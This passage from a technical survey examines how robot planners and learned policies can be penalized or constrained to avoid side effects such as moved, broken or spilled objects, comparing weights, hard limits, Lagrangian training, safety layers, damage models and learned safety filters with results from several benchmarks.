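Unreachability reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all possible states s:

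d(x; x′) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Here x is the current state, x′ the baseline and |S| the number of states. In a third grid world, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path that left it movable. Agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path.

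The measure grows with the damage, but unevenly. Suppose a table holds two cups, each either whole or broken. Four combinations are reachable at the start, two after one cup breaks, and one after both do. Breaking the first cup raises the measure by 0.5, and breaking the second raises it by only 0.25. With a hundred cups, the first would add about as much as the other 99 together.

Relative reachability is attractive because it needs no list of forbidden changes and, with γ = 1, ignores any change the robot could undo. But this means it wouldn't penalize the robot for pushing the cup around if the robot could push it back. It is also far from usable on a real robot. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds, and used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing.

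### Moving objects on purpose

Some tasks require the robot to move other objects. Russell and colleagues gave their packing robot a container with no gap large enough for the new item, so the arm had to push other objects aside as it lowered the item.

Their running cost therefore includes a term that rewards disturbance. For each object that overlaps the chosen spot, the cost falls as the object moves away. The weight of this term shrinks to zero over time so that the robot doesn't spend the whole task clearing space. During the insertion stage, the controller adds a penalty on force at the hand to its penalty on joint speed, and together they discourage hard or fast pushes.

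A separate planner accounts for the other objects earlier, when it chooses where the new item should go. It samples 300 positions in the container. In simulation, it places the item at each position, even if it overlaps other objects, and lets the physics push them apart for 30 steps. It then adds up how far each object has moved and picks the position with the lowest total. Upward movement counts ten times as much as sideways movement, because an object that pops up out of the layer shows that the item doesn't fit.

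This total is a net displacement computed before the arm moves, so it doesn't depend on the path the arm later takes. The controller that moves the arm has no term for keeping the total low.

On the real robot, the full system packed far more items than the two versions that lacked one of its parts:

| Version | Packed, real robot | Stopped by excessive force | Average force at the hand | Packed, simulation |
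|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 28 of 40 | 3 | 5.4 N | 93 of 100 |
| Random position | 7 of 40 | 4 | 5.0 N | 60 of 100 |
| Other objects ignored | 8 of 40 | 2 | 7.5 N | 78 of 100 |

Choosing the least disturbing position quadrupled the number of successes on the real robot. This result is good evidence that low disturbance and easy packing go together, since a spot that requires large rearrangements is also hard to reach. The researchers don't know whether the robot disturbed the other items less, because they measured the final position of the packed item but not those of the others. In early tests, they thought the force penalty reduced jams, but they ran no comparison without it.

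### Counting moved objects

Displacement is also useful for judging a robot after the fact, even if nobody put it in the cost. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, built a benchmark of 80 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. They object that earlier safety tests count any contact as a collision, so that nudging a cup by 2 mm and sweeping it off the table look the same. RoboPRO instead records a collision in two cases:

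- an object that isn't a target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6°);
- the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 N.

The experiments covered three policies that work from camera images and a written instruction. Each policy ran 20 times per task in clean scenes, which contained only the furniture and the objects needed for the task, and 20 times per task with 6 to 15 extra objects placed in the way.

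| Policy | Scenes | Success | Success without collision | Object moved | Furniture pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Clean | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| X-VLA | Cluttered | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| π0 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| π0 | Cluttered | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| π0.5 | Clean | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| π0.5 | Cluttered | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

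Clutter raised the share of runs that moved an object not involved in the task from 0.03 to between 0.27 and 0.37, while the rate for furniture barely changed. Most of the increase came with the first six extra objects. In the cluttered scenes, between a fifth and a third of successful runs included a collision, so the success rate alone overstates performance.

The displacement and force rates cover different objects, so the difference between them doesn't show that displacement is better at detecting damage. The force threshold applies only to fixed furniture, and the extra objects stood on the work surfaces, so there was little reason to expect more furniture contact. A 10 N threshold on the loose objects would probably have missed many of the collisions, since 1.2 N is enough to slide the cup, but RoboPRO doesn't report those forces. The displacement measure is also coarse, because a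 run that moves one box by 1.1 cm counts the same as a run that knocks everything on a shelf onto the floor.

The results also do not show what a penalty would achieve, because the policies had no running cost on force or displacement. They learned by copying 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner that avoids collisions.

Li and colleagues varied the demonstrations on 12 of the tasks. After training on clean scenes only, π0.5 succeeded in 24% of cluttered runs, and in 16% without a collision. After training on the same number of cluttered scenes, it succeeded in 55%, and in 38% without a collision. Training on clutter made the policy much better at finishing the tasks, but the share of its successes without a collision hardly changed, from 66% to 69%.

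## Weights, thresholds and hard limits

A designer who adds a penalty also has to choose its weight. A soft penalty is an undesired quantity that the designer multiplies by a weight and adds to the cost, so the planner can trade it against the goal. Suppose a harmful motion lowers the rest of the cost by G compared with the best harmless alternative, and does an amount h of harm. With weight w, the planner chooses the harmful motion whenever

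G > w·h

The weight is therefore a price: it sets how much progress is enough to justify one unit of harm.

### The price of a moved cup

Suppose the cost in the cup scene has three parts: 10 points if the hand doesn't reach the box, 1 point per metre that the hand travels, and w points per metre that the cup moves. The straight path is 0.4 m long and pushes the cup 0.2 m, so it costs 0.4 + 0.2w. The detour is 0.7 m long and costs 0.7. Standing still costs 10.

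| Weight w | Cost of pushing | Choice with the detour available | Choice if a low shelf blocks the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Push | Push |
| 1 | 0.6 | Push | Push |
| 2 | 0.8 | Detour | Push |
| 40 | 8.4 | Detour | Push |
| 50 | 10.4 | Detour | Stand still |

When a detour is available, the robot stops pushing the cup aside once w exceeds 1.5. Without a detour, w must exceed 48, because pushing saves 9.6 points instead of 0.3. A robot with a weight of 2 would look careful in tests on open tables but push cups aside under shelves.

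Very large weights can stop the robot even when a harmless path exists. Suppose the table holds 20 objects and the model wrongly predicts that each moves 1 cm whenever the arm moves. This adds 0.2w to the cost of every motion, so standing still has a lower cost than the detour once w exceeds 46.5.

The robot can also compromise badly, disturbing the cup without reaching the box. If the 10 points for missing the box shrink with the square of the remaining distance, a robot with no detour available stops (w + 1)/125 metres short of the box. With w = 10, it pushes the cup 11 cm and stops 9 cm short.

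*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses published reward functions for self-driving cars to estimate how far a car must drive per collision before driving scores better than refusing to move. Even under the strictest function, driving scored better at a crash rate 2,000 times the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. One defence of such lenient penalties is that a learning program would avoid driving under harsher ones, much as the simulated hand in the force experiments learned not to touch the block. The paper suggests starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

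### Weights without a common unit

In a latent planner, G is a drop in latent distance, while the harm may be measured in newtons, joules or metres. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025) that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, because it only sets the importance of one quantity relative to others that may have different units. Weights also rarely transfer between problems. The paper is about training neural networks, but the same is true of a planner's cost.

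The scale of latent distance is arbitrary too. *PhyLatent* notes that the latent vectors in its planning cost are not normalized to unit length. If retraining made them twice as long, squared distances would quadruple, and an unchanged penalty on force would have a quarter of its previous weight relative to the goal term.

The shape of the latent space matters as well as its scale. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a latent cost may not reflect how close a predicted outcome is to the goal, and they raised planning success by reshaping the latent space. A planner with a misleading cost, like the one in the two-room test of You and colleagues, could accept real harm to lower that cost without getting closer to the goal.

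The best type of cost can depend on the trained model. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, a learned temporal cost reached 98% success on both near and far goals with one model. With another released model of the same kind, the temporal cost reached 34%, while a simpler cost based on decoded position reached 70%. Huang and colleagues' path-scoring planner rescales its two scores to a similar spread before adding them, but its weight still ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 across four tasks.

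The length of the horizon also affects how heavily a side effect is penalized. A steady push that lasts the whole horizon adds five times as much to a summed penalty over 25 steps as over five, while the terminal cost is counted once in both cases.

### Sum, average or worst step

Averaging over the steps removes this dependence on the horizon, but it can also change which plan looks safer. Compare a brief knock with a long, gentle drag:

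| Plan | Sum of forces (N) | Average force (N) | Highest force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock: 5 steps, one of them at 9 N | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Drag: 20 steps, ten of them at 1.2 N | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The same knock, then 15 steps of waiting | 9 | 0.45 | 9 |

The knock has a lower sum than the drag but a higher average and a higher peak. If the robot waits after the knock, the knock's average falls below the drag's, although the cup is hit just as hard.

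The sum and the average rank plans identically when every plan has the same number of steps, but they can rank them differently when plans or whole episodes differ in length. The right measure depends on the harm. Whether a glass breaks depends on the highest force, while scratches and displacement build up over time, so using the highest force alone would make the drag look harmless however far it moved the cup.

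### Limits that progress can't outweigh

A hard constraint is a limit that no accepted plan may exceed, whatever the goal is worth. The planner solves

minimise φ(x_H) + Σ ℓ(x_t, u_t), subject to h(x_t) ≤ d at every step

where h is the harm, such as the distance the cup has moved, and d is the limit. With d = 5 cm, the 20 cm push is out whether reaching the box is worth 10 points or 10,000. The limit is in centimetres, so it keeps its meaning when the encoder or horizon changes. Ramirez and colleagues add that raising a limit is a visible decision, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

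A constraint can also select a plan that no weight would select. In one of their examples, the options lie along a curve where the task cost is cos x and the harm is sin x, for x between 0° and 90°. If the harm may be at most 0.8, the best allowed option has a task cost of 0.6. If harm is instead weighted and added to the task cost, any weight below 1 gives the lowest total to the option with a harm of 1, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives it to the option with no harm but a task cost of 1, and at a weight of exactly 1 these two options tie.

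Hard constraints have problems of their own:

- **There may be no allowed plan.** If the cup has already slid 6 cm, every plan breaks the 5 cm limit, including standing still. The controller needs a fallback, such as the penalty that replaced the 5 N limit in the tactile-skin controller once the force had exceeded it.
- **The limit applies to predictions.** The cheapest allowed plan often lies right at the limit, where a small model error is enough to break it. A designer can tighten the limit to leave a margin. But if one-step errors of 0.5 cm grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, the margin for a five-step plan is 3.7 cm, which leaves 1.3 cm of the original 5.
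- **Nothing below the limit counts.** Moving the cup 4.9 cm is as good as not moving it, unless the designer also keeps a soft penalty.

### Weights that adjust during training

For a policy that learns by trial and error, designers usually limit the expected harm instead of the harm at each step. They maximise the expected reward on the condition that the expected total harm per episode stays at or below d. The common method replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which the training program updates after each round:

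λ ← max(0, λ + η(h̄ − d))

Here h̄ is the average harm in the round and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. This can save a lot of tuning. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a network had to work with half its connections removed. Finding a suitable fixed weight took seven training runs, and a constrained method can do it in one.

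A limit on expected harm does not limit the harm in any single run. Suppose the shelf blocks the detour and the cup may move at most 5 cm on average. The robot pushes the cup 20 cm when the multiplier λ is below 48 and stands still when λ is above 48. The multiplier therefore fluctuates around 48, and the robot pushes the cup in a quarter of the runs. The cup moves 20 cm in those runs and 0 cm in the rest, which averages exactly 5 cm.

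Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this kind of switching can be unavoidable. In their example, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it does. They keep updating the multiplier while the robot works and include its value in the state given to the policy. The guarantee covers long-run averages and assumes that some policy can meet every requirement with some margin.

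The best-known use of a multiplier on a general robot policy is *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The researchers trained it further in simulated homes, drawing on a set of 150,000 scenes. Each unsafe event, such as hitting an obstacle, damaging fragile items near the target or knocking down a precarious object, added 1 to the harm. They set the limit at 20% of the harm done by the same kind of model after training on task reward alone.

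| Training | Find an object: success / harm | Pick up: success / harm | Find and pick up: success / harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82% / 12.4 | 91% / 7.1 | 61% / 43.4 |
| Harm subtracted from the reward | 75% / 4.8 | 92% / 7.5 | 45% / 18.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 87% / 1.9 | 93% / 0.4 | 64% / 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the multiplier cut harm by 84% compared with task reward alone, with slightly higher success. Of the fixed weights tested, none that met the limit matched its success rate. But the limit is set relative to a careless robot, and the robot trained with the multiplier still averaged about eight units of harm per episode on the hardest task. Training in simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised harm on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 and lowered success to 65%.

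In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) judge a trajectory by its worst step instead of a running total. They train a network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid all future violations. If so, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it uses only a signal that steers the robot back to safety. Because the two signals never apply at once, task progress can't offset harm during training.

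They compared this switch, on a simulated wheeled robot, with a version that used the same safety estimate as a penalty with an adjustable weight. The switch gave 54% success and a harm of 6.9, against 33% and 7.8 for the penalty. On the find-and-pick-up task, counting only episodes without a single violation, their method succeeded in 49% of episodes and SafeVLA in 34%. This count is stricter than the one in the table above, and about half of their method's episodes still fail it.

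*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar constrained set-up but takes the safety costs from the predictions of a video world model, so the limit depends on the model's accuracy, as it does in planning.

### A constraint layer on a finished policy

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions just before the robot carries them out. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a layer, called AEGIS. At the start, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its shape. The system then encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another.

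Let h now be the distance between the two ellipsoids. At every step, the layer finds the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −10h

The hand may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm away and 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away, and the limit reaches zero at contact. If the policy's action already meets the condition, the layer doesn't change it. The calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds.

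The test used 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects near the target or in the robot's path. Without the layer, 17% of episodes were free of collisions and 58% succeeded. With it, 69% were free of collisions and 68% succeeded. Success rose partly because the unprotected policy often knocked over objects that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, collision-free episodes rose from 17% to 60%, but success fell from 54% to 46%. According to the paper, the layer can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as higher above the table, and the policy may not recover.

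The layer comes with a proof that the hand won't collide, but collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes. The proof assumes that the system picks the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the hand. The system sometimes chose the wrong object or underestimated an obstacle's size. The constraint also covers only the hand, so the rest of the arm could still hit things.

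### Replanning forgets past harm

AEGIS limits the speed of approach at each moment, which needs no memory. A limit for a whole episode needs memory, because a limit on each plan starts afresh every time the controller replans. If each plan may move the cup up to 5 cm, and each of ten plans moves it 2 cm before the next one replaces it, the cup ends up 20 cm away.

A soft penalty doesn't prevent this either. Past harm is the same for every new candidate, so adding it to all their costs leaves the ranking unchanged. To enforce the limit, the controller has to store the harm so far, B, and require

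B + Σ h_t ≤ d

where the sum covers the harm predicted in the new plan. After two 2 cm pushes, only 1 cm is left.

The total should come from measurements. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent collects two kinds of reward and its final score is the smaller of the two totals. The first step yields either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses which kind to collect next. An agent that knows what it received can always even out the totals and score 4, while one that doesn't know picks the wrong kind half the time and averages 2. Replacing the measured reward with its expected value, (2, 2), doesn't help, because the agent still can't tell which kind it is missing.

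For a robot, this means the sensors that measured harm during training have to stay in use afterwards. If the robot replaced the measured displacement of the cup with the model's prediction, any slip the model failed to predict would not count against the budget.

Someone also has to decide when the budget resets. If a household robot's budget resets with each task, ten tasks that each move the cup 5 cm can move it half a metre.

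### When the best weights aren't the true ones

Treating weights as prices assumes that the planner minimises its cost well. Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They wrote down a true cost for a simulated car, with terms for collisions, leaving the road, lane position and speed. They then searched for the planning weights that gave the lowest true cost for the car's actual motion, trying 85 sets per scene. The controller planned five steps ahead in drives of 15 or 20 steps.

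| Scene | Main changes in the weights | Reduction in true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow car ahead | New penalty for staying in the centre of the current lane | 86% |
| Another car blocks the way to the right lane | Lower collision penalty, higher penalty for distance from the right lane | 24% |
| Car ahead hasn't chosen a lane | Lower penalty for driving on the lane line, higher penalty for low speed | 49% |

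In the first scene, the true cost did not favor any lane. Changing lanes lowered the total cost only after the five-step horizon, so the controller with the true weights stayed behind the slow car. The new penalty made it leave the lane. Adding a learned terminal cost to the true weights reduced the true cost by 60%, and combining the terminal cost with tuned weights reduced the true cost by 80%, so the short horizon was only part of the problem.

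The second scene is the hardest to reconcile with reading weights as values. The controller improves its plan in small steps, and with the true weights it got stuck in the left lane. With a lower collision penalty, it found the better plan of slowing down and merging behind the other car. Someone reading the tuned weights might conclude that the designer cared less about collisions, although the designer's true cost hadn't changed.

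A high weight on moving a cup might likewise mean that the designer values the cup, or that the model underestimates how far cups slide. A low weight might compensate for a model that predicts too much disturbance. The weights may also suit only the situations used to tune them. In the third driving scene, weights tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse on new ones than the true cost did. It is safer to judge how much harm a robot will accept by measuring what its executed motions do to the cup, in scenes with and without a way around it.

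## Damage that generic penalties cannot express

Choosing a good weight helps only if the penalty is larger for harmful motions than for harmless ones. When a harmful motion and a harmless one produce the same readings of motion, effort and force, a generic penalty is the same for both, and no weight or limit can change that.

### Equal signals, equal cost

Let r_t be the robot's own motion at step t, u_t its motor commands and F_t the forces on its sensors. Every generic penalty is then some function G of these signals over the whole motion:

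P = G(r_0, u_0, F_0, …, r_H, u_H, F_H)

G can be a sum, an average, a peak or an amount above a threshold. If the robot takes the same actions in two situations, A and B, and the three signals agree at every step, then G has the same inputs in both, so P_A = P_B.

If this is true of every candidate sequence and the rest of the cost is also the same in A and B, the controller ranks the candidates in the same order in both and picks the same motion, apart from chance differences in its search. A hard constraint on the same signals excludes the same plans in both. None of this depends on the damage, which can be zero in A and enormous in B.

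Suppose two lidded cups each weigh 0.3 kg and slide equally easily. One is empty, and the other has thinner walls and holds the last seeds of a rare plant. Each stands 0.2 m from the edge of the table, and the robot's straight reach pushes it off. Pushing either cup off takes 1.2 N and 0.24 J, and there is no further force on the hand once the cup has gone. To save the seeds, a designer has to raise the penalty until the robot goes around every cup, or stops when there is no way around. If one cup in a hundred holds something irreplaceable, a penalty high enough to protect it also keeps the robot from pushing the other 99.

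A disturbance cost has the same problem, because both cups move the same distance. A cost can distinguish two situations only if at least one of its inputs differs between them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves the equivalent result for latent states. If two states of the world have the same latent state, every safety check that uses only the latent state and the action gives the same result for both, so the check is wrong at least once if the action is safe in one and harmful in the other. The paper also distinguishes information that the camera never captured from information that the encoder discarded. A better encoder can recover only the discarded information, so it would not reveal seeds inside a cup with a lid.

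Real situations rarely match so exactly. A full cup usually weighs more than an empty one, so its penalty is larger. But the same penalty also protects a mug of cold coffee more than an empty heirloom cup.

### Kinds of damage

The table gives examples of damage that a penalty on speed, effort or force can miss, and what a cost would need to include instead.

| Kind of damage | Example | Would a disturbance cost catch it? | What a cost would need |
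|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on worth or meaning | The cup of seeds, a chess game in progress | It counts the movement but not its importance | A value for each object or arrangement |
| Small force, large result | A switch, a tap, a glass at the table's edge | The glass, if the horizon includes the fall; the switch and tap barely | What each control does, and where objects can fall |
| No contact | Heat, water dripping on a laptop, an arm blocking a doorway | No | Temperatures, liquids, and where people need to go |
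| Later, or from something left undone | A fridge left open | Only if it tracks the door and closing it lowers the cost | The state to restore, and by when |
| Many small contacts | A forearm that rubs the same painted shelf on every reach | No, if the shelf stays put | A running total for each object |
| Contamination and marks | A gripper that touches raw chicken and then a clean plate | No | What the gripper has touched, and what must stay clean |
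| Slow or gentle motion does more harm | A pan left on a hotplate | No | How the damage grows with time |

In the chess game, a disturbance cost can rank damage in the wrong order. Sliding the board 5 cm with 20 pieces on it moves the pieces a metre in total but leaves the game unharmed, whereas moving one bishop 5 cm to the next square changes the game.

Pushing a glass the last centimetre over an edge takes about 0.012 J. After falling 0.75 m, the glass hits the floor with 2.2 J, nearly 190 times as much. The extra energy comes from gravity, so it never passes through the robot's motors or sensors. Opening a tap or turning on an oven likewise releases water or energy from elsewhere.

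A robot can damage an object without touching it. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks with hazards before, during and after the motion. In one task, a bottle stands on a coffee can, and the robot is told to put the can on a plate. If it moves the can without first removing the bottle, the bottle falls, but the task still counts as a success because the can reaches the plate. This can happen even when the lift is slow and gentle. A disturbance cost would include the bottle's fall if the model predicted it.

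In another task, a robot carries a dumbbell near a fragile pair of glasses. Passing directly over them with a firm grip neither moves nor breaks them, but the dumbbell could slip and fall on them. A clearance cost would need information about which object is heavy and which is fragile. An arm parked across a doorway is harder still to penalize, because its speed, jerk and contact force are all zero. The cost would need information about who wants to pass.

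Closing the fridge door takes time, effort and contact, so generic penalties on these favor the harmful outcome of leaving it open. A disturbance cost summed over each step also favors leaving it open, just as it favors leaving a pushed cup where it is. A cost on net displacement favors closing the door, but only if the plan is long enough to include closing it. Luo and colleagues keep their simulation running for five seconds after the robot completes the task. This is long enough to detect an orange rolling off its plate after the robot lets go, but food in an open fridge takes hours to spoil.

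Repeated contact is a partial exception, because G can depend on the whole history of forces. A penalty on force above a threshold does not count light rubs, however many there are, but a penalty on the running total does. Duration can also matter. *SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for writing and checking requirements on robot behavior, includes a test in which robots turned on a stove and put a moka pot on it. One policy succeeded in all 50 runs and another in 49, but some runs broke a 140 N force limit, mostly with brief rises and sometimes with a sustained press. The researchers replaced the limit with a requirement that the force stay below 280 N and that any force above 140 N drop back within 0.5 seconds.

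*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) limits the peak contact force at each step, while another benchmark, ManiSkill-HAB, caps the cumulative force of the robot's collisions. But a total for the whole robot doesn't show where the wear occurred. A hundred light rubs can wear through the paint on a single shelf but may leave no trace if they are spread over a hundred objects.

Contamination depends on which things touch and in what order. *SafeManip* (2026) classifies contact by the pair of things involved, with no force threshold. The robot may touch the object it is handling and any fixture the task requires, such as a door handle, but lasting contact with almost anything else breaks the rule. This would catch a light but lasting touch on food. To catch a robot that touches raw chicken and then a plate, a rule must also track earlier contacts, because touching the plate was harmless before the robot touched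 the chicken.

Slow motion can do more harm when damage builds up over time. In an experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from overheating. Speed and jerk penalties apply to lifting the pan but not to leaving it at rest. Gripping too gently can also cause damage. Two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.4 must each press with at least 3.7 N to hold a 0.3 kg glass, so a controller that limits each finger to 3 N drops it.

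### Where contact force is a good guide

Despite these gaps, generic penalties are very practical because they need no list of objects or knowledge of what people care about, and they apply even to objects the designer never thought of. The tactile-reaching controller of Jain and colleagues needed only touch sensing and no model of its surroundings before contact. Methods that depend on recognizing objects can fail when recognition fails, as the AEGIS constraint layer did when it picked the wrong obstacle.

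There is also a physical argument for limiting force. Leaving aside air, heat, liquids and whatever the robot carries, an arm can move, bend or break something only by pressing on it or pulling it. A force limit therefore works well if the damage grows with the contact force, the arm has sensors at the point of contact, and the harm happens during contact. Crushing a box, snapping a branch and denting a panel all fit this description. Jain and colleagues had a similar setting in mind.

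The strictest version of this approach allows no force on anything except the target. It would protect the seeds, the chess game, the switch and the glass at the edge, and the robot would need to recognize only one object. But it would not protect the laptop under a dripping cup, the food in the fridge, or the bottle on the coffee can, since the robot touches only the can. It would also stop the robot from reaching into a bush or a full cabinet. Raising the force threshold to allow those tasks would let the arm push light objects again, and the harm would then depend on which objects it pushed.

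### Computing damage for each object

One way to add the missing information is to model how each object breaks. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, did this in simulation by giving every object a health value that starts at 100. For mechanical damage, they split the contact forces on an object into a part along its acceleration, F∥, as in an impact, and a part across it, F⊥, as in a squeeze. The loss of health at each step is

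Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

E is the load the object can withstand without damage, Λ is how quickly it loses health above that load, and α and β set its sensitivity to impacts and squeezes. Similar formulas cover damage from temperatures outside a safe range and from contact with liquids. Suppose α and β are both 1, and E is 5 N for an egg and 50 N for a pan. A 10 N squeeze damages the egg but not the pan, although a penalty on the robot's own force would be the same for both.

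When the researchers subtracted the damage from the training reward, a policy trained from scratch placed a plate without damage in over 80% of attempts, compared with almost none for a policy trained on the task reward alone. They also trained two policies on demonstrations of shelving a cereal box and pouring water near a laptop. One learned only from demonstrations in which every object kept at least 95 health, and the other from demonstrations by people who had no damage display. In 20 trials each on a real arm, the first behaved unsafely in 15% and the second in 75%, with similar rates of task completion.

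People had to enter the damage thresholds by hand, though the researchers hope language models can help with this. In the model, loads below the threshold E do not accumulate, so an object still has a health of 100 after a thousand light rubs. Health also does not account for an object's value, so a cracked heirloom and a cracked jam jar can lose the same amount.

### Rules written for each task

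The benchmark in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 simulated household tasks in six families and checks each robot run against a written safety rule. The rules use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They combine two patterns, one requiring that a condition always be true and the other that a condition stay true until something else happens. A small program checks the rule at every step and records the first violation without stopping the robot.

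The simulator provides the basic facts about damage, none of which is a speed or a force. An object counts as dropped when it reaches the floor, and as toppled when it tilts by more than 45° in some tasks, or more than 15° if it holds liquid. A spill means losing more than 15% of the liquid.

In the jar task, the robot has to close a jar and carry it to a marked place, and the jar must stay on the table until it is closed. A robot that lifts the open jar and closes it on the way can use similar forces and end in the same state as one that closes it first. By endpoint invariance, the terminal cost is then the same for both, but the rule distinguishes them because it includes the order of events and the state of the lid.

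The researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 8,000 demonstrations that completed the task and obeyed the rule. The table gives the results for π0.5, the most successful of the four, in the standard scenes.

| Task family | Safety rule | Completed safely | Completed but broke the rule | All runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Nothing topples, falls or spills | 80% | 0% | 0% |
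| Cabinet | Nothing near the drawer topples or falls | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Lid | The container stays on the table until the lid is on, and never falls | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Stack | Nothing topples or falls during unstacking | 20% | 8% | 25% |
| Jar | The jar stays on the table until closed, and stays upright | 27% | 5% | 38% |
| Dusty | The robot never touches or drops the food | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Across the four fine-tuned models, 6% to 21% of the successful runs broke the rule. In the lid task, which had some of the worst cases, GR00T N1.6 succeeded eight times and broke the rule every time, so a check of the final scene would have passed all eight runs. Two versions of π0 had nearly the same success rate (32%), but one broke the rules in 24% of its runs and the other in 18%.

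Models without the fine-tuning appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but they completed almost no tasks. In half to four-fifths of their safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. Among runs in which the robot did touch something, π0.5's safety rate improved from 46% to 79% with fine-tuning.

Stating the safety rule in plain English in the robot's instructions had mixed effects. In runs where the robot touched something, the instruction raised π0.5's compliance with the jar rule from 61% to 74%, but on the stack task it lowered compliance from 70% to 62%.

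Peng and colleagues then tested three of the fine-tuned models on a real arm, using one clutter scene and a shortened cabinet task, with 30 runs for each model and condition. A person judged the runs because the automatic check needs the simulator. In the clutter scene used for training, the models broke the rule in four of 90 real runs and none of 90 simulated ones. When the researchers recolored the target or moved the objects, the models broke it in 53 of 90 real runs and again in none of the simulated ones. Across all 12 combinations of model, task and condition, the simulated rate of safe completion predicted the real rate well (a correlation of 0.88), but the simulated violation rate did not (0.09).

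The rules don't cover some kinds of damage in the table above. None requires the robot to do something eventually, such as closing the fridge. The robot could always close it later, so checking each step can't establish a definite violation. Under such a requirement, a robot that stood still would also count as unsafe. The lid rule therefore allows the robot to leave the container open forever, as long as the robot doesn't move the container. The clutter rule allows the robot to slide an upright cup 20 cm across the table, which would count as a collision under RoboPRO's 1 cm limit.

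### Learning failures from labeled images

Someone has to write each of these rules and supply the facts it uses. For a spill, it can be easier to show examples. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a classifier ℓ on camera images that people had labeled as safe or failed. It takes a world model's latent state z and returns a negative number for a failure. A planner could add this to its running cost, but a classifier of visible failures reacts only once the candy is on the table. They therefore trained a second function, V, by practicing in the world model's predictions:

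V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′))

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if the failure has already happened or if no sequence of actions can avoid it, so in principle it is already negative while the vase is in mid-air. The safety filter lets the robot's usual policy act while V stays above a small margin, and otherwise switches to the actions that keep V as high as possible.

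In simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. The usual policy's training reward already penalized toppling, but the policy still toppled blocks in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the rate of success without toppling from 64% to 80%. In one example where the arm knocked the blocks, V turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28.

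A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers paired the filter with a policy trained on lifts of a sealed bag, so the policy's training included no spills from careless lifts. The policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. Three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. A penalty on speed or force would not have separated good grips from bad ones, because lifting by the open end was safe and lifting sharply by the closed end was not.

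The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colors, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags were stiffer and moved in ways the world model had not been trained on. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the general problem. A world model can predict a harmless outcome in a situation missing from its training data, and the filter then allows the action.

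Labels also can't add information that the sensors lack. In the wax experiment, an infrared camera supplied the labels, and the limit was 72°C. A filter that used infrared and ordinary images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only ordinary images failed in 85% of them, because wax looks much the same just before it overheats.

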